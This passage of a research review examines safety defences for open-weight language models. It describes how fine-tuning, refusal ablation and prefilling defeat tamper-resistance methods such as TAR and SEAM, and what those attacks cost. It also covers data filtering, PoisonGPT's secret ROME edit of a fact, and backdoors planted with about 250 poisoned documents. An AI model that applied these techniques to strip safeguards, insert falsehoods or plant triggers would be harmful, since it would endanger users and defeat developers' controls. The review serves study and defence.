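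The results also depended on which attacks the team had simulated in training. TAR was less reliable against LoRA, a low-compute method that an amateur would probably try and that none of the simulated attacks used. A two-stage attack broke early versions, raising the biology score to 58.7%. After the team added a short version of that attack to the training, the score under the full attack fell to 29.7%. The team sees this as evidence that TAR can be patched, though such patching is possible only before release.

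Honest users can fine-tune a TAR model on some subjects but risk damaging it with others. Fine-tuning the biology version on economics raised its economics score by five points and barely changed its biology score. But when TAR defeats an attack, the attacked model also does badly at everything else, so Tamirisa and colleagues warn ordinary users to keep the protected subject out of their training data. They built much of their hazardous biology data from texts and questions on ordinary biology, so a biology laboratory that fine-tuned the model on its own papers might well ruin it by accident.

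### How SEAM makes harmful training backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang introduced another defence, SEAM, in 2025 as a "self-destructive" language model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe its aim as making any harmful fine-tuning degrade the model's general performance.

SEAM works on gradients. A gradient is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast a loss rises as that weight increases. Fine-tuning lowers the loss by moving the weights in the opposite direction. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful text and g_u the gradient for useful text. SEAM measures how far they point the same way with their cosine similarity:

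sim(g_h, g_u) = (g_h · g_u) / (|g_h| |g_u|)

The cosine similarity between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. SEAM trains the model to lower this value towards −1.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient of its loss is g_u = (3, 4) on useful text and g_h = (−3, −4) on harmful text. An attacker who takes a step against g_h with a step size of 0.01 moves the weights by (0.03, 0.04). This lowers the loss on harmful text by 0.25, as the attacker wants, but it also raises the loss on useful text by 3 × 0.03 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.25, so the model gets worse at useful work as fast as it gets better at producing harmful text.

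Two further terms train the model away from harmful answers and towards refusals. SEAM has no separate term for preserving ordinary ability. Its designers found that training on refusals kept the model more stable than such a term did.

The arithmetic in the example holds only for small steps near the released weights. As an attack continues, both gradients change and may not stay opposed. Finding out whether the trap lasts long enough to stop a real attacker requires experiments.

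### What outsiders found when they fine-tuned the defended models

The first doubts about TAR concerned the order of the training examples, which should not matter. Tamirisa and colleagues report that Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, shuffled the examples differently and got varying results at 1,000 steps. TAR's developers traced this to a bug that made widely used software ignore their settings and reuse example orders from training in the tests. With the bug fixed, protection was consistent for 500 steps but unreliable by 1,000. They also found that the data meant to preserve ordinary ability contained hazardous material, which had left the model vulnerable to certain prompts, and they retrained it on cleaned data.

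Qi and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to clearly defined threats that they have examined rigorously. A single run can be misleading even without a software fault. *Representation noising*, or RepNoise, is an older defence that trains a model to internally turn harmful material into something like random noise. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) repeated one attack on RepNoise three times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The harmfulness scores were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, where lower is better. The first run alone would have made RepNoise look far stronger than it was.

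Hossain and colleagues built the TamperBench toolkit to try to standardize such comparisons. It scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each combination of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and recorded the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. A model's worst-case score is its highest across the nine attacks.

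The limit is relative to the starting score, so a model that starts at 0.45 has to stay above about 0.405, while one that starts at 0.18 only has to stay above 0.162. This prevents an attacker from seriously damaging the model further, but it doesn't penalise a defence that had already weakened the model. Readers have to check the starting scores for that earlier damage.

All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. Other researchers had already defended five of them, all versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and most of those five did no better than the original. TAR did best, lowering the worst case by 0.12 from the original's 0.88. But its MMLU-Pro score before tampering was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the original. About 0.08 of that loss came from the model failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

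So TAR had already lost 60% of its exam score, while Hossain and colleagues would reject an attack as too damaging at a 10% loss. Few people would choose such a model for legitimate work, and an attacker wouldn't choose it either while undefended models of the same size are freely available.

These results are much worse than those Tamirisa and colleagues reported for TAR, partly because that team averaged over 26 attacks, whereas Hossain and colleagues searched for the best attack on each model. Searching for the best attack is closer to what a determined attacker does, since someone who tries 40 settings needs only one to work. TAR's strongest results were also for suppressing biological knowledge, while TamperBench tested refusals.

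Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models at its default settings. Two cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09 and still failed to keep average harmfulness below 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Some of these defences had been designed for milder threats, so the team added a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. They also searched for better settings for two of the defences, Booster and a version of TAR. Against the weakened attack, the tuned Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, and the tuned TAR cut Llama 3's from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full attack, every combination still had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. Such a defence is therefore useful mainly to a company that runs customers'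 fine-tuning on its own servers.

### Attacks that need no training

Kuo and colleagues tried two attacks on TAR and SEAM that involve no fine-tuning: refusal ablation and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer so that it begins by agreeing. They trained the defended models themselves, using the refusal version of TAR, and had another AI model judge whether the answers were harmful.

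An 8-billion-weight Llama model trained with SEAM complied with 2% of the requests in one standard set before tampering and 73% after ablation. On a second set, compliance rose from 0% to 96%. The same model without SEAM reached similar rates, 85% and 97%. Prefilling alone had little effect on models of this size but worked better on some smaller ones.

TAR resisted ablation better, with 26% on the first set of requests and 62% on the second. The size of its advantage is uncertain because the published figures conflict. On a third set, TAR's result is 33% in one table and 77% in two others.

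The headline figures also overstate the attack's success, because the researchers made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any of them complied. For SEAM, a single version chosen at random answered only 4% of the first set of requests. When the researchers instead chose the version that did best on a separate group of requests, it answered 58%, and the best five together answered 69%. An attacker therefore needs a short search to find an effective version. For TAR, the best single version answered 6% of the first set, hardly more than the 5% answered with no attack, and 30% of the second.

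The defences again reduced the model's ability somewhat. The original model scored 68.0% on MMLU, the SEAM version 63.0% and the TAR version 47.4%. Ablation then changed each score by less than two points, so an attacker who used it on the SEAM version would keep nearly all of that model's remaining ability.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, also argues against testing defences only with fine-tuning, because people who run a model on their own computers can instead manipulate prompts or internal activations, which requires far fewer resources. One of the three models it examines is a small Llama with a self-destructive defence.

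### Why protection against one attack fails against another

TAR and SEAM both defend against fine-tuning, which changes the weights in many small steps, using the gradient to determine each one. TAR is meant to leave the attacker at a starting point where no small step brings much improvement. SEAM is meant to ensure that every step that makes the model more harmful also makes it less capable. Refusal ablation is a single edit that doesn't follow a gradient, so it doesn't need small steps to bring improvement, and it doesn't trigger the loss of capability that SEAM builds in.

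TAR's objective averages over the attacks that the developer simulates and doesn't restrict how the model behaves after other kinds of changes. Protection may still carry over to similar attacks, as it did when training against 64-step attacks protected the model from 500-step attacks, but it may fail against attacks that work differently.

Another explanation, from Kuo and colleagues, is that most of the harmful knowledge is still in the model. Anyone who gets around the refusal can therefore access it.

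Their partial remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning or ART, applies TAR's idea to ablation. During training, ART computes a refusal direction at each layer, removes whichever one does most to make harmful answers likely, and then adjusts the original weights so that the edited copy is worse at producing such answers. A second term keeps the unedited model refusing. The team tested ART alone and in combination with the other defences, using an 8-billion-weight Llama:

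| Defence | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Harmful answers after refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART helps against ablation but not against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR helps against both, though the model still gives harmful answers to 43% of requests after one attack and 67% after the other. TAR looks much weaker here than in the earlier experiment (83% harmful answers after ablation, compared with 26%), which may be because the two experiments used different judging models.

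SEAM's result for fine-tuning is surprising because SEAM was designed to stop harmful fine-tuning. Only a tenth of the attack's examples were harmful, so the trap may have had little harmful data to act on. Kuo and colleagues don't report the fine-tuned model's general ability, so it's unclear how far it had degraded. But a completely collapsed model would be unlikely to give answers that a judge considered harmful 73% of the time.

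ART also made a small Gemma model with no other defence refuse more harmless requests, raising the share it refused from 0% to 11%. The team did not try an attack designed specifically to defeat ART, and earlier defences tended to fail against such attacks.

### What a step of fine-tuning costs

Resistance to 500 training steps is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because that much training can cost less than a dollar. Suppose each step processes 64 short texts of 256 tokens (word fragments) each, which is similar to some of TAR's tests. Then 500 steps process 500 × 64 × 256 ≈ 8.2 million tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 3.9 × 10^17 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its maximum of 10^15 operations a second would do this in about 16 minutes, which costs about 55 cents at $2 an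 hour.

The estimate is rough, and full fine-tuning may need more memory than one chip has. Several chips can share the work, though, which shortens the time and leaves the bill about the same. Other assumptions change the answer without making the attack expensive:

| Attack | Chip time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps, 8 billion weights | 16 minutes | $0.55 |
| The same with texts eight times as long | 2.2 hours | $4.40 |
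| 10,000 steps with short texts | 5.5 hours | $11 |
| 40 attempts of 500 steps each | 11 hours | $22 |
| 500 steps, 70 billion weights | 2.4 hours | $5 |

Even the 10,000 steps in the third row exceed what any of these defences has been shown to withstand. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but in tests by outsiders the best withstood several hundred.

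Defending a model takes more computing than attacking it. TAR's 750 rounds of 64 steps come to 48,000 simulated steps, 96 times as many as a 500-step attack. Because the developer trains the defense only once, this could still be worthwhile if every attacker had to run a separate attack, but attackers can share the modified model, as they already do with abliterated models.

Besides paying for computing, an attacker has to find or write suitable examples, get the training code to work and recognise whether the result is any good. This could take an inexperienced person days or put them off altogether, so a tamper-resistant model may have some value against such attackers. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that this advantage will shrink as AI models become able to do the engineering for the attacker. Only the cost of the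 attempts would then remain, and that cost is currently small.

Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get round any such defence, and describe tamper resistance as a supplement to other measures. They also suggest that developers may have a legal reason to use it. American-style tort law expects a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and a developer might be liable if anyone can easily turn its model to harmful use. Present defences are so weak and damaging, however, that a court might reasonably hesitate to call them a precaution every developer should have taken.

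### Larger models and models that lack the knowledge

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, which are far smaller than the best open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues ran a few trials on larger models. After a LoRA attack, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 for harmfulness, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version, and a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a smaller Qwen model. Size by itself evidently gives no protection, but these larger models had no special defences, so the trials don't test whether TAR would work better or worse on them. Tamirisa and colleagues expect the computing needed to be an obstacle, because TAR already needed eight data-centre chips for a model with 8 billion weights.

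The tests also provide little evidence about defences that rely on the model not knowing something. TamperBench covers only defences based on refusal, and Kuo and colleagues also tested whether attackers could get past a refusal. TAR's biology version does target knowledge, but it tries to suppress what the model has already learned. A developer could instead keep the dangerous material out of the training data from the beginning. Refusal ablation would then uncover little, and an attacker would have to teach the model the subject.

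## Models trained without dangerous material

Keeping dangerous text out of a model's training data protects against misuse in a different way than teaching the model to refuse. Suppose a developer trains one model on text that includes a private ten-digit phone number, then teaches it not to give the number out. The developer trains a second model on the same text with the number deleted. The first model's weights may still encode the number, and a jailbreak or refusal ablation could extract it. Even if the second model never refuses a question, it can only guess the number, with a one in ten billion chance of being right.

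Scientific knowledge is harder to delete from a model than an isolated fact such as a phone number, because the model may be able to infer what is missing from related facts. It may also be able to read the missing information in a document that the user supplies, and an attacker who has the weights can train the model on the deleted material. The useful measure of deletion is therefore how much work it takes to restore the knowledge.

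Safeguards added after the main training tend to be easy to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) explains this by quoting Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and that a little more fine-tuning revives them. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six such defences on four open-weight models by running the attack for longer. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than at release.

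### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its training text

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless enough to publish, as a stand-in for dangerous material.

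Their filter had two stages. The first searched for keywords that another AI model had extracted from scientific papers on the hazardous topics. Any document with fewer than two of these terms passed, which let through about 92% of the main training set. In the second stage, a small language model called ModernBERT estimated the probability that each remaining document contained hazardous material. The team had trained ModernBERT on about 198,000 labelled examples. The expert-labelled ones were scientific papers, so the team added versions rewritten as lectures, exams and articles to help it recognise the subject in other kinds of text.

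The "strong" filter skipped the second stage and discarded everything the keyword search caught, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training set and 9% in a shorter final phase of training. The "weak" filter worked the same way on the main training set but used both stages in the final phase, where it removed about 5%.

Using both filter stages throughout took the most computation. Building and running that filter took 2.62 × 10^20 operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10^22 used to train the model. About two-thirds of the filter's operations went into producing and labelling examples for ModernBERT, and a developer could reuse those examples for later models.

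### What the filtered models knew

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test with four options per question. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that doesn't show the model the options together, and counted the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice. Guessing would score about 25% on both versions.

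| Training data | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The strong filter reduced the model's score to chance when the answer options were hidden, but when they were shown, the filters removed only about half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. Some of the remaining margin may come from general skill at multiple-choice questions, which the team suspected after one of its attacks worked only when the options were shown. Scores on general tests barely changed.

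The unfiltered model scored at most 18 points above chance, so the filters had only a modest amount of knowledge to keep out.

### How much fine-tuning it takes to teach the subject back

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the hazardous topics, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards applied after training. They mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' scores for hazardous biology. A customer who adapts a filtered model to office work is therefore unlikely to restore the hazardous knowledge by accident.

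Ten thousand steps is a lot by the standards of TAR and its rivals, but the computing is still cheap. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier for attacks on TAR, training a model with 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens would take about nine hours and cost $18. Training a model with 70 billion weights on the same amount of text would cost about $180.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that this isn't much, and suggest that finding the text may be the main obstacle. They think a good training set could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, though this is only a rough guess. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to develop, and the papers in its collection were already public. Detailed instructions for a weapon would presumably be much harder to collect. But only one group would have to do the work, as with abliterated models.

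In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a way to increase the amount of text an attacker needs. They trained models on filtered data and, between the ordinary training steps, adjusted the weights to make the models worse at predicting medical text, which stood in for a dangerous subject. A 1-billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model's predictions as a model trained with filtering alone. Even 20 times $18 is only $360, so the method would matter mainly if suitable text is scarce.

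O'Brien and colleagues also tried a cruder method, adding false biology to the training data hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

### When the user supplies the missing information

A filtered model can still use information it finds in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when they were given the summary. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but none of the combinations of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary.

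Many models now have search tools, so an attacker may not need to find the paper themselves. The researchers point out that the attacker could use the search tool directly, which would limit how much the model adds. This seems right for a model that can do little more than repeat a paper, but a stronger one might combine several papers or explain a step that the attacker would otherwise get wrong.

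On a closed service, the same weakness could be useful. A provider could train a model without the sensitive material and connect it to a database of that material only when vetted researchers use it.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI tested the danger of an open-weight release more directly by attacking its own model before publishing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers assumed an expert attacker who had at least a million dollars to spend on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behavior that earns high scores on tasks.

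One kind of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It brought refusals close to zero while preserving ability on general tests. For biology, the team added specialist questions, laboratory procedures with planted errors, and practice at using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver must find hidden text, often by exploiting a flaw in a program.

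The biology training raised scores substantially. The released model scored zero on long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the human expert baseline. The retrained model remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though it had practised that task. The team attributes most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the lack of refusals.

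OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, one of its leading closed models at the time. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On four further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models performed about equally on average. The cybersecurity training hardly helped, and the model still performed worse than o3. Neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general problems such as managing time badly or misusing tools.

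The study also concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". OpenAI had halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for its closed model o4-mini, which had similar general ability. After the researchers removed refusals from both models, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

This result is weak evidence against thorough filtering. If a fact appears in dozens of papers, removing half of them will usually leave it in the training data, and o4-mini may have differed from gpt-oss in other ways that affected the comparison. Casper and colleagues take the result as a sign that the effectiveness of filtering depends on how a developer does it, and note that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed. OpenAI also did not try training gpt-oss on the documents it had filtered out, and its researchers acknowledge that doing so might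 have made the model more dangerous.

### How OpenAI reasoned about the release

The model card says OpenAI asked two questions before publishing the weights. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach OpenAI's High level, which in biology means meaningfully helping novices create known threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach this level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

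The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that on most tests another open model already scored about as well. OpenAI hadn't retrained the competing models, so their worst-case abilities were probably higher than the comparison suggests. This supports the decision to release.

The researchers acknowledge the well-known flaw in reasoning from marginal risk, which is that each release can be only slightly more dangerous than the last while a series of them still reaches a dangerous level. A developer should therefore also ask how dangerous its model is in absolute terms. OpenAI asked this in its first question, although the answer depended on its own definition of High and on its own staff finding the best attack.

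Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) describes worst-case testing under malicious fine-tuning as "currently uncommon in practice". Most of the studies it cites for this claim are from 2025, so it is better evidence about that year's releases than about those of 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) argues that such tests should be a necessary step before release. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, helped to write the framework, but it appeared after that model's release, and Z.ai's endorsement of the tests is not evidence that it has run them.

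### Why filtering suits knowledge better than behaviour

Filtering has worked much less well against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, who filtered toxic and other harmful text from training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked some of Maini's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

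Their speculative explanation is that technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while a disposition needs no precise knowledge. A model that has never read about a particular virus cannot easily deduce which mutation makes that virus spread. But a model that can write a polite letter already has most of what it needs to write an abusive one, and a few examples can supply the rest. Similarly, answering harmful requests draws on the general habit of answering questions, which no filter could remove without making the model useless.

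Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues suspected that a model has to learn about harmful behaviour to avoid it. This may be true of toxicity, but it doesn't seem to hold for technical subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models on data with most medical text removed, then taught them to refuse medical questions. The filtered models learned this better than an unfiltered one. Apparently a model can recognise that a question is about medicine without having learned the answer, so a developer can combine filtering with refusal training.

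Even within science, how well filtering works depends on the breadth of the subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Casper and colleagues list niche scientific topics among the failures, possibly because a model can learn much about a narrow topic from text on neighbouring ones.

### Safety pretraining under refusal ablation

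Developers can also shape a model's behaviour by rewriting or adding to its training data, as well as deleting from it. Maini and colleagues call this safety pretraining. Starting from SmolLM2, a small open model with 1.7 billion weights, they produced versions with different training data. They trained one only on text that a classifier had rated safe. They trained others also on unsafe passages rewritten to be educational or cautionary, labels marking harmful text, example refusals, or all of these.

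In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this behaviour survives refusal ablation, which erases a refusal direction from a model's activations. They gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after ablation, and used ChatGPT-5 to judge whether each response was a refusal.

The model trained only on safe text refused fewer harmful requests after an edit erased one direction in it. Adding rewritten passages produced the most refusals before the edit, but many of them disappeared too. The versions that also had labels or example refusals lost fewer, and the version with all of these additions lost very few. The researchers suggest that mixed training spreads the signals for refusal across many features of the model, so erasing one direction leaves the others working.

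The finding supports the distinction between knowledge and disposition, because removing unsafe text alone did not make refusal durable. It is weaker evidence that the full recipe is safe. The team used one standard form of the attack and didn't search for the best direction to erase in each model. In their tests, it had no effect on Alibaba's Qwen3, although earlier research had found the related Qwen 2.5 highly susceptible. Kuo and colleagues had to search among edited versions to get past SEAM, and a similar search might succeed here. The judge also recorded only whether a model refused, so a wrong or useless answer counted the same as a dangerous one.

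### Costs and lost science

Filtering takes little computing power, but Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may not discover a faulty filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from the beginning. Filtering also has to handle images and many languages, and it doesn't help with models that are already public.

Another objection is that filters delete useful science. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much. The second stage of their weak filter discarded any document that ModernBERT rated more than about 1% likely to be hazardous. When they raised the threshold to 50% and used both stages throughout, the filter removed only 0.94% of the main training documents. Much of what the stricter filters discarded was therefore probably harmless, and a vaccine researcher might notice its absence even though average test scores hardly changed.

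Rathi and Radford reduced this loss by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. An article about sport may contain two sentences about an injury, and a document filter must either keep those sentences or discard the whole article. With token filtering, the developer keeps the article but doesn't train the model to predict the medical words. In a stricter version, the developer also replaces those words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to the model's ability in neighbouring biology than document filtering did. Token filtering can't solve the problem entirely, because some knowledge that helps to make a vaccine would also help to make a weapon.

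The overlap is probably worse in computer security. A defender looking for a flaw in a program needs much the same skills as an attacker, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two. OpenAI's results suggest this would be difficult. Extra training on security challenges did little to improve gpt-oss, which failed mostly at general skills such as using tools. If hacking ability depends mainly on skill at programming and completing long tasks, filtering out texts about hacking would leave most of it intact.

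### Whether the results carry over to larger models

The models in these experiments are much smaller than the best open-weight models. The largest that Rathi and Radford trained had 1.8 billion weights, about one sixty-fifth as many as gpt-oss-120b. Encouragingly, though, the effect of filtering grew steadily with model size, from 61 million weights upwards. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were filtered instead, a model of that size matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing.

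Models trained on proteins instead of ordinary text give mixed evidence. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion weights. The filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at modelling viral proteins without harming their performance on other proteins. However, Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* warns that harmful knowledge may persist in the internal layers of biological models despite filtering, and that common techniques can recover it.

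Larger models also train on more text, which gives a filter more chances to miss something. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens, one in a thousand of them hazardous, and the filter catches 97% of those. About 300 million hazardous tokens would remain, nearly as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. These should be less effective because they would be scattered through the training data instead of concentrated at the end. But Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models that learn more from each example will need stricter filters. Rathi and Radford found that even an inaccurate filter can work well if the developer sets it to remove more text, though it then removes more harmless material too.

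## Downloaded models altered in secret

People who download an abliterated model generally know it has been altered, because it is labeled that way. But an uploader can also alter a model without disclosing it. The user then runs the model in good faith, and the harm falls on them or on whoever relies on its answers.

In the best-known demonstration, from 2023, Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open-weight model from EleutherAI with 6 billion weights, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT* how they uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real name. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not mention the sabotage. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril publicly admitted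 what it had done.

The misleading name was the weaker part of the attack. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its page, so the trick depended on a user misreading or mistyping an address. The edit was harder to notice. The original and edited models differed in accuracy by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language. But Huynh and Hardouin report no other test, and ToxiGen has nothing to do with the Moon, so the small difference is weak evidence that the edit would escape detection. A history test that asked about the altered fact would have exposed it.

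Still, no test can cover every fact a saboteur might choose. If an edit changes the answer to one question in a million, a random test of 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including an affected one. Huynh and Hardouin are right about this limit, although they were promoting a product for proving where models come from and give no evidence that the model misled anyone in practice.

### How ROME changes one fact

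Mithril Security used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Meng, Bau and colleagues developed this method to study how language models store facts, and described it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

They first looked for where a model recalls a fact, using a procedure called causal tracing. They ran the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they recorded the activations as the model predicted "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one activation from the first run, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

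The team did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the original answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations in one middle layer, at the last fragment of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between fragments of text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each fragment separately. The feed-forward parts had much more influence at that point, so Meng and colleagues concluded that these parts retrieve facts about the subject.

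ROME therefore treats one grid of weights in a feed-forward part as a lookup table. The grid W receives a list of numbers k that stands for the subject, and its output Wk stands for what the model recalls. The editor needs a different output, v, that leads the model to the false answer. The computer finds v by adjusting it until the model gives that answer in varied contexts, while keeping the model's general idea of the subject steady. In simplified form, the edit is

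W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the subject is k = (1, 0). The grid's output is (2, 1). To change that to (5, 1), the formula replaces the top row with (5, 1) and leaves the bottom row unchanged. An unrelated subject, (0, 1), produces (1, 3) before and after the edit, but the output for a similar subject, (0.6, 0.8), changes from (2, 3) to (3.8, 3). The more a subject resembles the target, the more the edit changes its output. The full formula reduces this interference by using statistics from Wikipedia text to keep the change away from directions that are common among other subjects.

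Like refusal ablation, the edit adds the product of a column and a row of numbers to the model's weights. In GPT-J, it changes one grid of about 67 million weights, roughly 1% of the total.

### What a false fact disturbs

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting 2,000 false facts into GPT-J, each into a fresh copy of the model:

| Method | Prefers the false answer | Prefers it after rewording | Prefers the true answer for similar subjects |
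|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

ROME is far more precise than ordinary fine-tuning, which spread the false answer to most of the similar subjects. But the drop from 83.0% to 78.9% means that Huynh and Hardouin overstate ROME's precision when they say an edited model answers every other prompt accurately. Fifteen volunteers also rated text from ROME-edited models somewhat less fluent than text from models altered by a more constrained kind of fine-tuning.

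An edited model may also expose the change by making related false claims. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine. The edits also work in only one direction. A model edited to name Gagarin as the first man on the Moon may still describe his career correctly when asked about him, and a careful user could notice the contradiction.

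ROME changes one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues point to a follow-up method designed for many. Casper and colleagues review later research on editing and list problems with generalisation, scale, interference with other changes to the model, and ripple effects. Ripple effects arise because facts depend on one another. If Gagarin landed on the Moon, for example, then the Soviet Union got there first, and many other answers should change too. Somebody who rewrote a whole period of history would therefore probably leave more errors that a test could detect than somebody who inserted one lie.

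The theory behind ROME is less well supported than its results. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports differences between where causal tracing locates a fact and where editing works. This is a problem for scientists studying how models store facts, but not for a saboteur, who only needs the edit to work.

### How little poisoned text a backdoor needs

PoisonGPT gives its false answer to anyone who asks about the first Moon landing. A backdoor is harder to find because the bad behaviour appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, which may be an odd string of characters, a phrase or a topic. An attacker creates a backdoor by training the model on a mix of ordinary examples and examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour.

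Someone who fine-tunes a model and uploads it can choose every training example. An outsider can also publish poisoned text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it for training. In that case, an honest publisher may unknowingly release a model with a backdoor.

Researchers used to assume that such an outsider would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on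 over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

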